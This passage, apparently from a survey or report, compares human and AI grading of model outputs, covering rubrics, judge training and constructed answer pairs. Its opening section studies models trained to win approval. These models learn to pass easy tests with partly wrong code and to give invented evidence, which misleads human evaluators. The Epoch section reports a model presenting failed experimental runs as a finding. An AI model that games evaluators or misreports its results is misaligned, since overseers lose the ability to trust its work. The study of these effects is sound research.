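Wen and colleagues also tested what happens to human verdicts when a model learns to win approval. They chose two tasks whose questions had known answers, so that they could tell when people were wrong.

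In the programming task, the team first trained a model with 7 billion parameters to imitate reference solutions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, to simulate the students' habit of running a few easy tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test, and the problems had 34 tests on average.

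In the reading task, another 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The team trained one version of the model with a reward model based on people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. The human evaluators were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per answer.

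For each task, people evaluated the model's answers to 250 questions from before and after reinforcement learning. They didn't know which version had written an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice. The table shows how often they were wrong, and how many more of the wrong answers they approved after the model was trained.

| Task and source of reward | Verdicts wrong before | Verdicts wrong after | Rise in wrong answers approved |
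|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 points |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 points |

The training barely changed how often the models were right, but people's approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points for the programs and by 6.0 to 9.4 points for the reading answers. In one of the reading trials, people judged the answers less accurately than chance.

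The evaluators' comments help explain why. After training, the programming model wrote partly wrong programs that passed the tests people devised, made fewer of the common errors they looked for, and wrote code that was harder to read. The reading model gave selective or invented evidence for wrong answers. People also became more confident in their wrong verdicts, so discarding low-confidence verdicts would not have solved the problem. The confidence figures are only a rough guide, because the pay scheme discouraged people from saying they were unsure.

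These results support Tan and colleagues' worry that presentation can outweigh correctness, and carelessness doesn't obviously explain them, since people earned more for being right. They show that labels get worse when a model learns to satisfy the people checking it. They don't show that labels get worse as questions get harder, because the questions stayed the same. The programming result may overstate the problem, since the team built the students' main weakness into the reward. The reading result with Chatbot Arena votes is harder to dismiss, because those votes are widely used as a source of human preferences and the team had not designed them to mislead anyone.

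The models were small, and no one has established that the effect would be the same size with current models. The effect alone doesn't justify replacing people with AI judges, because the AI checkers that Zhou and colleagues tested also caught fewer wrong answers as the models writing those answers got stronger.

### Helping people to check answers

These people may have failed because they had too little time, and the answer keys in the same experiment support this explanation. People with no time limit had written the programming tests and settled the correct answers to the reading questions, with three to five people working on each reading question. So human judgment was good enough to serve as ground truth when people had time and, for the reading questions, when several people judged each one. Wen and colleagues accept this, but they consider such labels too expensive for large-scale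 training or evaluation.

Giving graders a good answer for comparison also helps. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance work such as architecture, data analysis and web apps. Human evaluators compare each AI-made product with one that a paid professional made for the same project, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Graders don't have to imagine what good work would look like, but someone has to pay a professional to produce it first.

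AI can also help people find errors. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), trained a model to write critiques of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the model caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. It also reported bugs that did not exist, but contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms. This suggests that experts' time may be better spent checking suggested errors than searching for errors unaided.

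Labellers who see an AI's reasoning may adopt its mistakes. When a labeller's vote on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the labeller GPT-4's reasoning. Labellers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Such a change could correct the labeller's mistake or copy one of GPT-4's, and an open-ended question has no answer key for checking which happened.

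GPT-4 made errors that could have misled people. One problem was to find the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which is $280. GPT-4 solved it correctly, but when asked to judge two wrong answers, $115 and $295, it set out the correct sum, gave the total as $295 and declared that answer accurate. A labeller who trusted this judgment would have recorded GPT-4's mistake as a human label. Current models are much better at arithmetic, but any error that a labeller doesn't spot can still end up in the labels this way.

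Changing labels after reading an AI's verdicts matters more for testing than for training, because a test based on the changed labels will favour that AI and others that make similar mistakes. Labellers can reduce the problem by recording their own verdict before they see the AI's, as they did on MT-Bench, so that researchers can keep both verdicts.

Developers can also choose graders more carefully, and in some fields AI judges do not yet match the best available people. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. All three failed the written part, in which candidates draft a legal judgment. AI judges also marked the papers, and their marks often differed from the official examining committee's. The models date from 2025 or earlier and the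 exam covered law, so the results are only indirect evidence about code or mathematics.

Even well-chosen graders with expertise can be inconsistent, though a simple check can catch the error. Schipper read seven of eight competition reports in one evening and found, using a script to check the scores, that the standard had slipped by three quarters of a level along the way. This is one person's experience.

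### Expert grading at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave AI models tasks from its own work and had its staff, who know that work especially well, grade the results by the standards they apply to human employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the round published in October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received roughly the background a new employee would get and had one attempt per task, with no human help.

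*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading requirements on average. The staff would still have rejected or sent back the work on every task, and the models may have met mainly the easier requirements.

One error shows why this kind of work is hard to grade automatically. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A program could confirm that the experiment had run and that a report existed, but a grader had to understand how the experiment worked to see that the finding was false.

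An earlier trial at Epoch AI had a similar result. A researcher asked Claude Opus 4.5 to analyse some data and write an article about it. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the article "looks ok on the surface" but had so many problems, including factual errors, that the researcher would rather have rewritten it from scratch. A labeller with only three minutes to check the article might well have missed these problems and approved it.

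Hand-grading also revealed differences between models that automatic scores rated about equally. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, compared six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were roughly level at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. When graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. None of the six met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre.

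The gap might be larger or smaller on another organisation's tasks. The graders also used their own organisation's standards, which are appropriate for deciding whether Epoch could use the work but less so for ranking models in general. The specific faults are still informative, whatever the exact scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

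Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. If the same models had replaced the expert graders on tasks like these, they would have ranked some of the worse work first.

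## What a new task or a new criterion demands of old labels

Epoch AI's graders applied the standards of their own workplace. Even if every grade was right, a magazine editor could not use them to learn which of the same reports would interest readers. The third premise of the argument against human labels generalises from cases like this and holds that people have to label again when the task or the criterion changes. How far that is true depends on what the graders recorded and on whether a judge can apply a standard from a description alone.

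### What a verdict leaves out

The label "A is better" merges several criteria into one result. As *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, such a comparison doesn't show which aspects of an answer were right or wrong. It also doesn't record how much each aspect counted.

HelpSteer2 keeps more information because its annotators rated five attributes separately. Suppose someone asks how to remove mould from a bathroom. Answer A explains it in everyday words. Answer B uses technical chemistry terms, so it is a little less helpful to the person who asked. The ratings below are invented, but the weights are the ones used to convert HelpSteer2's ratings into preferences.

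| Attribute | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 4 | 3 |
| Correctness | 0.8 | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 1 | 3 |
| Verbosity | −0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| Weighted sum | | 7.35 | 7.80 |

B wins. With weights w and ratings a and b, it wins whenever

Σ wᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢ) > 0

Only helpfulness and complexity differ here, so the sum is 0.65 × (−1) + 0.55 × 2 = 0.45. A developer making an app for the general public might not value difficult vocabulary and set the complexity weight to 0. The sum becomes −0.65 and A wins, without anyone reading the answers again. If the annotators had recorded only "B is better", the developer could not tell that A wins under the new weights.

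Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA changed the weights in much the same way. They found the five weights by searching for the combination that did best on RewardBench. When they used their reward model to train chatbots, they kept the first three weights and dropped those for complexity and verbosity, and A wins under that formula too.

Now suppose the developer also cares about safety, since bleach gives off toxic gas when mixed with some other cleaners. A safety term needs a safety rating for each answer, which can't be derived from the five existing ratings. NVIDIA did ask annotators to mark each answer as safe or unsafe, separately from the five attributes. But its guidelines mainly covered problems such as hate speech, illegal activity, profanity and stereotypes, so an answer that left out the warning about bleach would probably have passed, and someone would have to read the answers again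 to rate them for safety.

Reweighting also works less well for some attributes than others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, HelpSteer2's annotators reached 0.79 on helpfulness and correctness but only 0.43 on coherence and complexity, so a developer who gave complexity more weight would be relying on noisier labels. Helpfulness and correctness are also hard to separate, because their scores have a correlation of 0.94. Some of this overlap may come from how people grade, since the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to compress several criteria into a few overall impressions.

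The importance of a criterion can also change with the answers. In the original HelpSteer dataset from 2023, helpfulness had a correlation of 0.63 with coherence and 0.85 with correctness. In HelpSteer2, which used answers from stronger models, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.94. Wang and colleagues suggest that accuracy mattered more in deciding which of the newer answers were helpful because nearly all of them were coherent. The questions and the annotation process also changed, so the stronger models may not account for the whole difference. But if they are right, the weights implicit in an overall verdict can go out of date as the answers change.

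### Putting the criterion into words

A developer can describe the new criterion to the judge instead of collecting new labels. A rubric is a written list of criteria, sometimes with weights or a description of what earns each score. Prometheus, one of the judges that did badly outside its own test, was an early example. Its users supply a rubric and a reference answer, as Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues recount in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (2026). Its developers reported results comparable to GPT-4's when both were supplied. Its successor, Prometheus 2, scored only 75.3% on RewardBench in NVIDIA's comparison, but RewardBench doesn't come with rubrics, so the score is weak evidence of how well Prometheus 2 follows one.

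Better evidence comes from *GREEKBARBENCH* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI judges on free-text answers to Greek bar exam questions. Lawyers wrote the rubrics by highlighting the facts, legal articles and analysis in a reference answer and marking the words that an answer had to cover. The team measured how closely each judge's ranking of models, and its confidence in that ranking, matched those of two lawyers. The highlighted answers improved the match for five of seven judges, with GPT-4.1 mini rising from 0.72 to 0.86, but the weakest judge fell from 0.54 to 0.37. The rubrics reduced the need for human grading, but checking the judges on this new task still took 1,305 new scores from the lawyers.

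Changing a judge's instructions may also have little effect on its verdicts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) varied the instructions to the judge for Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chatbot requests. Running the same judge again with no changes altered the outcome on 21.2% of requests. Telling it to prioritise accuracy raised that figure by 6.7 percentage points, with little effect on the total score. Accuracy may already have counted for a lot, but a developer who adds a criterion should compare individual verdicts with those from an unchanged rerun before concluding that the criterion worked.

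### Judges that plan their own criteria

Writing a rubric for every task takes work, so Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, had the judge do it. Their method, EvalPlanner, splits a judgment into three parts. The judge writes a plan z from the question x, follows it in written reasoning e about the answers a and b, and then gives a verdict y:

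p(y | x, a, b) = Σ_z Σ_e p(y | e, z, x, a, b) · p(e | z, x, a, b) · p(z | x)

The last factor contains only the question, so the judge must settle on a plan before it sees the answers. This makes it harder to choose criteria that suit an answer it already favours.

In one example, the task is to extract a restaurant's name and type from a text about a French pub called The Phoenix. The judge plans to check that each answer gives both items accurately and adds nothing else. It also writes a reference answer with "French pub" as the type, then marks both answers down for writing "pub". This questionable criterion doesn't affect the choice because it lowers both answers equally, and the judge picks the one without extra details.

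The team trained EvalPlanner on about 22,000 preference pairs built so that the better answer was known. J1's developers later reused these pairs. For each question, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote five plans and carried out each one eight times, half the time with the answers swapped. The team then trained the model on these judgments with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, favouring those that reached the right verdict. EvalPlanner scored 93.9% on RewardBench, compared with 84.0% for the original model and 93.3% for a rival trained on 80,000 pairs. When trained on only 5,000 pairs, EvalPlanner scored 92.3%.

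Planning may not account for much of this. In a smaller experiment, a judge trained to give only verdicts scored 86.2%, and one trained to imitate successful plans and reasoning scored 86.8%. Adding DPO raised the second score to 90.5%. Plans written as a list of criteria did worse than free-form plans, with a score of 83.9%, no better than the original model.

The most relevant test for new criteria is FollowBenchEval. In each of its 205 pairs, only one answer meets every constraint in the question, such as a 20-word limit. Training raised consistent accuracy from 52.2% to 65.4% for a judge based on Llama 3.3, and from 44.4% to 56.6% for one based on Llama 3.1. On the hard questions in JudgeBench, the Llama 3.3 judge gained 8.0 points and the Llama 3.1 judge gained 0.6.

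EvalPlanner seems better suited to new tasks than to new preferences. A judge can work out that a mathematics answer needs checking step by step, but it can't tell from a question about mould that a developer's customers dislike jargon. The training labels also determine which plans count as successful, so training doesn't favour a criterion that made no difference to those labels. Self-written criteria can even reduce accuracy. In *C2* (2026), a reward model that reasoned before judging did worse when it also used rubrics it had written itself.

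### Rubrics as training rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, used rubrics to train models on questions that a program can't easily mark. OpenAI models wrote a separate rubric for each question, usually from a reference answer. The rubrics averaged 7.5 items, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version of the method, a judge marks each item as met (c = 1) or not (c = 0), and the reward is

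r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 for the four kinds of item. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 to avoid overcorrection. The rubric has two essential items, three important ones, one optional item and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that uses the formula and the patient's data correctly and explains the test result, but recommends the full 780, could meet items worth 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. It would earn 0.38 despite the dangerous advice.

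In the other version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall, but it hides the weights again. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) notes that finding a judge's real weights requires testing each criterion separately.

The team trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, 20,000 science questions. The best version achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with training on a judge's scores without a rubric. GPT-4o mini was the judge in both the training and the HealthBench test, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from learning to produce answers that this judge scores highly. This is less of a concern for the multiple-choice result.

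Another experiment compared sources of rubrics. It used 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric from a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric from physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric from a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

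The last two are close enough to treat as equal. A model could therefore replace the physicians as rubric writer, but it needed a good reference answer from an expert or a stronger model. An expert's reference answer can help grade any number of later models' answers to the same question, whereas a label applies only to the answers the expert read. A new question still needs a new reference answer, and Gunjal and colleagues found that one generic list of criteria for all questions worked worse than a separate rubric for each question.

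### Criteria that people discover while grading

These methods mostly assume that a person or a model can state the criteria before grading begins. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, argue that people often can't. They asked nine developers who had built on language models to create automatic checks for a simple task. GPT-3.5 had to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. The developers graded some outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen proposed criteria and chose the checks that best matched their grades.

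The developers needed criteria to grade outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift." Some developers wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and some reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them at first rejected any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs decided that it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. One developer gave bad grades to outputs that seemed acceptable, to be consistent with earlier grades.

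The standard behind old labels can change within a single session of up to 40 minutes, which is a serious problem for the labels but less of one for rubrics that people can revise. If a developer adds a criterion, an AI judge can quickly regrade every output, while human graders would have to start again. The developer still has to keep reading outputs to find out what the rubric lacks.

Some drift may also not be progress. Developers who accepted "most" instead of "all" might have understood the task better, or they might have lowered their standards to fit a weak model. A study of nine people working on an unfamiliar task can't show which. Their criteria might have become more stable with time, but Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the criteria depended on the outputs, and new models produce new outputs.

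Rubrics can fall behind during training for the same reason. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that compares a model's answers as the model trains and adds criteria for newly noticed errors or strengths. The method improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone.

### Fitting a judge to people's grades

If people can't fully state their criteria, a judge might learn them from the grades. Learning from grades could also help when groups read the same criterion differently. Two developers in Shankar's study wanted no hashtags in the outputs, but one meant that the model should ignore any entity named in a hashtag, and the other only wanted the # symbol removed. *HelpSteer* (2023) also warns that its ratings may not match what people outside the United States find helpful, because all its annotators lived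 there.

Janusko and colleagues adapted judges to one group's grading of a shopping chatbot. They put 32 trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of the judge's instructions and adjusted only those vectors until the judge's scores came closer to the human ones. The method needs few trainable numbers, but the team didn't show that it needs few labels. They used 9,615 chatbot replies, each rated by three people for bias, toxicity and personalisation, or about 29,000 ratings per criterion, and reported no run with fewer.

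The toxicity results suggest that better instructions can deliver much of the improvement that comes from training on labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.54 against the human ratings with a short rubric, partly because it reversed the scale. With the annotators' longer guidelines, it scored 0.64 without training on labels. The soft prompt raised the score to about 0.75 with the short rubric. For bias and personalisation, the longer guidelines helped some models and hurt others, while the soft prompts outperformed the guidelines in every case.

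Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people slightly better when it had the trained vectors and no written rubric. A judge can therefore learn how a group grades from its grades, even if the group never states its criteria. It would also learn any inconsistency in those grades, so this doesn't solve the problem of criteria that change halfway through.

Other methods need far fewer labels. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, leave the judge alone and correct its scores afterwards. They treat the judge's underlying score as

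Z_judge = β · Z_human + γ · X

where X is a feature such as the answer's length. If a judge overrates long answers, γ is positive, and subtracting γX removes the excess. With so few numbers to estimate, the team could test the method with between 20 and 320 human labels, and it brought six judges closer to human ratings. But it can only correct for features that someone has thought to measure. If the judge takes no account of whether an answer warns about bleach, and nobody has measured it, the correction can't help.

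In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead try to recover the criteria behind old verdicts. A language model proposes a criterion that would explain why one answer won, checks whether a judge using it reaches the same verdict, and revises it if not. The method then selects a varied set from all the criteria. From 70 preference pairs, it produced a rubric that raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from about 74% to 81%. A reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78%. The judge already had most of its ability without the rubric, so the result doesn't mean that 70 labels can replace 26 million in general.

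The recovered criteria are also guesses, because different criteria can explain the same verdict. If people preferred the technical answer about mould, the model might list technical language as a criterion when they actually liked a tip that only that answer included. A developer can at least read the rubric and delete a criterion that looks wrong, which is much harder with a preference encoded in a reward model's weights.

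## Building answer pairs whose better member is known in advance

Constructed answer pairs don't require human grades. Usually, a model other than the judge answers a question and then writes a deliberately worse answer, so the builder knows which answer is better before anyone reads them.

Wang and colleagues at Meta used pairs like these in 2024 to train a judge called the Self-Taught Evaluator. EvalPlanner and J1 were later trained partly on Meta's pairs, and *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) plants errors in answers about images. *CASTLE* (2026) describes a new search service that had no user traffic to learn from and took its relevance labels from pairs of contrasting listings.

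### How Meta made its pairs

The method has six steps:

1. The team started with WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, sorted the prompts by category, and the team kept 20,582 that it had classed as reasoning.
2. Mixtral answered each prompt in the ordinary way. This became the better answer.
3. Mixtral then wrote an altered prompt, closely related to the original but different in meaning, and answered the altered prompt as well as it could. This became the worse answer.
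4. A judge compared the two answers 15 times, with written reasoning. The team kept one judgment at random from those that picked the intended winner, and dropped the pair if there were none.
5. The team trained Llama 3 70B to write the judgments it had kept.
6. The newly trained judge took over step 4, and training began again from the original Llama. The team went through five rounds.

The worse answer is competent and would satisfy someone who had asked the altered question. Since the same model wrote both answers, a judge can't easily pick the better one by formatting or tone, so it has to check them against the prompt.

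Mixtral also wrote the judgments for the first round, so the judge was not trained entirely on its own output. The judge from that round scored 83.9% on RewardBench. The score was 80.0% when Llama judged Mixtral's answers instead, and 81.4% when Llama wrote both the answers and the judgments.

### When the label is wrong

Suppose a prompt asks for a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The first answer removes duplicates, sorts the remaining numbers and returns the second largest. The altered prompt asks for the second-largest number counting duplicates, so a good answer to it sorts the list without removing duplicates.

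| List | First answer returns | Second answer returns | Correct for the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| [7, 4, 2] | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| [5, 5, 3] | 3 | 5 | 3 |

A judge that tries only the first list will find no difference between the answers. The second list shows that the first answer is right and the other is wrong, which matches the label.

Now suppose that Mixtral had overlooked the word "distinct" when it wrote the first answer. Both functions would return 5 for [5, 5, 3], and neither would be better, but the label would still favour the first. If the first function also crashed on short lists, the label would favour the worse answer. Writing q(y | x) for the quality of answer y as a reply to prompt x, the label is right only if

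q(first answer | x) > q(second answer | x)

Meta's method makes it likely that the first answer is better but doesn't check that it is. The method can fail because the first answer is bad or because the altered prompt is too close to the original. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, had already used answers to neighbouring prompts to build LLMBar, a test for judges. They warned that such an answer may also be correct for the original prompt, so they checked the pairs by hand and corrected or discarded the bad ones.

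It does have the filter in step 4, but the filter is lenient. If a single judgment picks the intended winner with probability p, and the 15 judgments are independent, the pair stays in the training set with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

If a pair's label is wrong and the judge picks the truly better answer nine times out of ten, p is 0.1. The pair still has a 79% chance of staying in the training set, along with a judgment that favours the wrong answer. A correctly labelled pair that the judge gets wrong nine times out of ten has the same chance. Leniency therefore keeps hard pairs, which is useful, but it also keeps mislabelled ones.

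The filter also checks only the verdict, so if two judgments reach the same verdict, it treats one that traces [5, 5, 3] through both functions the same as one that praises the first answer for its clear comments.

Wang and colleagues don't report how many of their labels were right, but Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) checked a related method by hand in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in answers by OpenAI's o3 by swapping cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing a name with a related one or reversing a logical condition. On difficult prompts, mostly in software, mathematics and logic, the change did spoil 92.2% of the 64 answers they checked. In creative writing, it spoiled only 59.4% of 32. This makes sense, since a different place name makes a factual answer wrong but may not harm a story. Constructed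 labels therefore seem much more reliable where answers can be definitely wrong.

### Where the gains came from

Llama 3 70B is a 2024 model, and its scores are low by current standards. The results are still useful for comparing sources of labels. All figures are percentages on RewardBench:

| Judge | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B before judge training | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
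| Constructed pairs, round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Constructed pairs, round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| HelpSteer2 human labels, round 1 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| HelpSteer2 human labels, round 3 | 87.0 | 95.0 | 74.2 | 91.2 | 87.8 |
| Score-only reward model, HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |

Five rounds of training on constructed pairs, without human preference labels, raised the judge's score from 75.4% to 88.3%. A judge trained on human labels from HelpSteer2 scored 85.6% after one round, 1.7 points ahead of the first judge at the same stage, but levelled off at 87.0% after further rounds. The judge trained on constructed pairs therefore finished 1.3 points ahead. The usual summary overstates this lead because it compares 88.3% after five rounds with 85.6% after one. Given the number of questions in each category, an overall score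 has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so some of the 1.3-point lead could be luck. A reward model trained on the same human labels scored slightly higher than either judge.

The starting score of 75.4% is also slightly too low for a fair comparison. It comes from the public leaderboard, where Lambert and colleagues included a fifth group of older test sets at half weight. The trained judges' scores average only the four categories in the table. Across those four categories, the original Llama scored 76.1%, so the gain was 12.3 points.

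Of those 12.3 points, Chat Hard contributed 6.3, safety 5.6 and reasoning only 0.6, even though every training prompt came from the reasoning category. The reasoning score peaked at 83.9% in the third round and then fell to 81.0%, below its first-round level. Most of RewardBench's reasoning questions compare a correct program with a buggy one, and the rest compare a human solution to a mathematics problem with a faulty one from a model. Human labels are supposed to be hardest to get for these tasks, so a substitute would be most valuable there. But the first HelpSteer2 judge scored 5.7 points higher on them than the final constructed-pair judge, although NVIDIA had left prompts containing code out of HelpSteer2.

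The method seems to do very well on Chat Hard, but this may be partly because the test resembles the training data. Of its 456 questions, 226 come from the parts of LLMBar in which the worse answer is a reply to a similar prompt, and a judge trained on Meta's pairs has seen thousands of pairs of this kind. But the resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because when the team built pairs from coding prompts instead of reasoning prompts, the trained judge scored 55.9% on Chat Hard, lower than the original Llama.

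Gains on the other tests were smaller. On MT-Bench, agreement with human labellers rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, about the same as a GPT-4 version from early 2024. Agreement rose by 8 points on coding questions and fell by almost 4 on role-play, though each category has only ten questions. The overall gain may be small partly because people agreed with each other only 81% of the time. On the validation split of HelpSteer2, consistent accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.6%.

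The judge also still had a position bias, even though training had shuffled the order of the answers and balanced the verdicts. On RewardBench, the final version was right 91.1% of the time when the better answer came second and 85.5% when it came first.

### Other prompts and other bad answers

Wang and colleagues also trained judges for one round on other sources of pairs. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they paired answers that matched the known solution with answers that didn't. For safety, they used existing human preferences, which means the safety judge still relied on human labels.

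| Source of pairs | Overall | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, reasoning prompts | 83.5 | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 |
| WildChat, coding prompts | 79.4 | 55.9 | 85.3 | 79.7 |
| GSM8K, known solutions | 79.3 | 58.8 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| Human preferences about safety | 79.6 | 55.4 | 87.0 | 78.8 |

Each source tended to help most with the category it resembled. But every source raised the safety score by at least 10 points, even school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety. Much of the safety gain in the main experiment therefore probably came from a general effect of judge training that almost any correctly labelled pairs might have produced.

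How the bad answer was produced also mattered. Asking a model directly for a bad answer to the original prompt gave a judge that scored 80.7%, about three points lower than the judge trained with altered prompts. Zeng and colleagues' experience suggests why. When they asked GPT-4 for answers that looked good but were unhelpful or wrong, most came back either correct, which makes the label false, or obviously wrong, which teaches the judge little. Answering a slightly different question produces a subtler failure without requiring the model to write badly.

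Combining constructed pairs with human labels helped very little. Judges trained on five mixtures of the pairs with HelpSteer2 scored between 83.3% and 85.8%, with no clear trend as the share of human labels grew. HelpSteer2 alone gave 85.6%. In another experiment, a judge trained on HelpSteer2 wrote the judgments of the constructed pairs. A judge trained on those judgments scored 87.0% after one round, 3.1 points more than without this start, but a second round did not improve the score. A modest set of human labels might therefore reduce the number of training rounds needed without raising the final score.

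### Where people still come in

Wang and colleagues describe their method as using "no human annotated preferences in the training loop". This is accurate, but people contributed a good deal outside the loop. They wrote the WildChat prompts, although prompts are not judgments and a service with users collects them anyway. More importantly, Meta had already tuned the starting model, a version of Llama, to human preferences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a starting model whose judgments are already reasonable. The tests of the finished judge also relied on human judgments.

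The method still saves work, because nobody had to read and label 20,000 new pairs. When a better model comes out, a developer can have it answer the same prompts and their altered versions to get pairs with current answers. But these pairs can't update the preferences the starting model already has. If users come to prefer shorter answers, a pair whose worse answer addresses the wrong question contains no information about that change.

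Developers can build pairs for a new criterion if they know how to violate it on purpose. In the earlier example about removing mould, deleting the bleach warning from a good answer would produce a pair labelled for safety, and nobody would have to re-rate old answers. One of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' four kinds of planted error works this way. Their example removes a condition from a database command, so that it deletes every user's account instead of only the inactive ones. But someone has to think of the criterion first, so constructed pairs don't help with standards that people discover only by reading answers.

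### Planted errors and real ones

Constructed pairs train a judge to catch the errors that the builder planted. If strong models make other kinds of error, this training may not help the judge much when it grades those models' answers.

JudgeBench is a fair test of this, because its worse answers contain errors that strong models actually made. Saha and colleagues ran a version of the Self-Taught Evaluator on the pairs written by GPT-4o. Its consistent accuracy was 48.3%, compared with 50.3% for Llama 3.1 70B without judge training. On the coding pairs, it scored 38.1% against 50.0%. The set has only 350 pairs, 42 of them in coding, so the gaps amount to seven pairs overall and five in coding. The results give no sign that the training helped, but the gaps are too small to be good evidence that it did harm.

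The same judge scored 73.6% on RM-Bench, compared with 64.9% for Llama 3.1. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect small differences in content without being swayed by style. Together, the results suggest that constructed pairs made the judge harder to distract but no better at working out whether a difficult solution is right. This is uncertain, partly because Saha and colleagues tested a different version of the judge from the one in the 2024 paper. Their version scored 90.0% on RewardBench and may have started from a different Llama.

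Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested judges on a practical job, picking the best of ten answers from one model. They measured how much a judge helped as

h = (p_judge − p_default) / (p_best − p_default)

where p_default is the model's score with its single most likely answer, p_judge is its score with the judge's choices, and p_best is its score if someone always picked the best answer available. Suppose a model gets 60% of problems right by default and could get 80% with perfect choices. The Self-Taught Evaluator's average h was 0.095, which would take the model to 61.9%. Two other judges of the same size, SFR-Judge and Skywork-Critic, reached 0.171 and 0.177, or about 63.5%. Choosing at random would have lowered the score.

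The two better judges had scored only about three points higher on RewardBench. Zhou and colleagues point out that RewardBench pairs come from different models, so a judge can sometimes identify the better answer by its style, which is harder when one model wrote all ten answers. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of constructed pairs, because SFR-Judge had trained on 680,000 pairs and Skywork-Critic on 80,000, compared with about 20,000 for the Self-Taught Evaluator.

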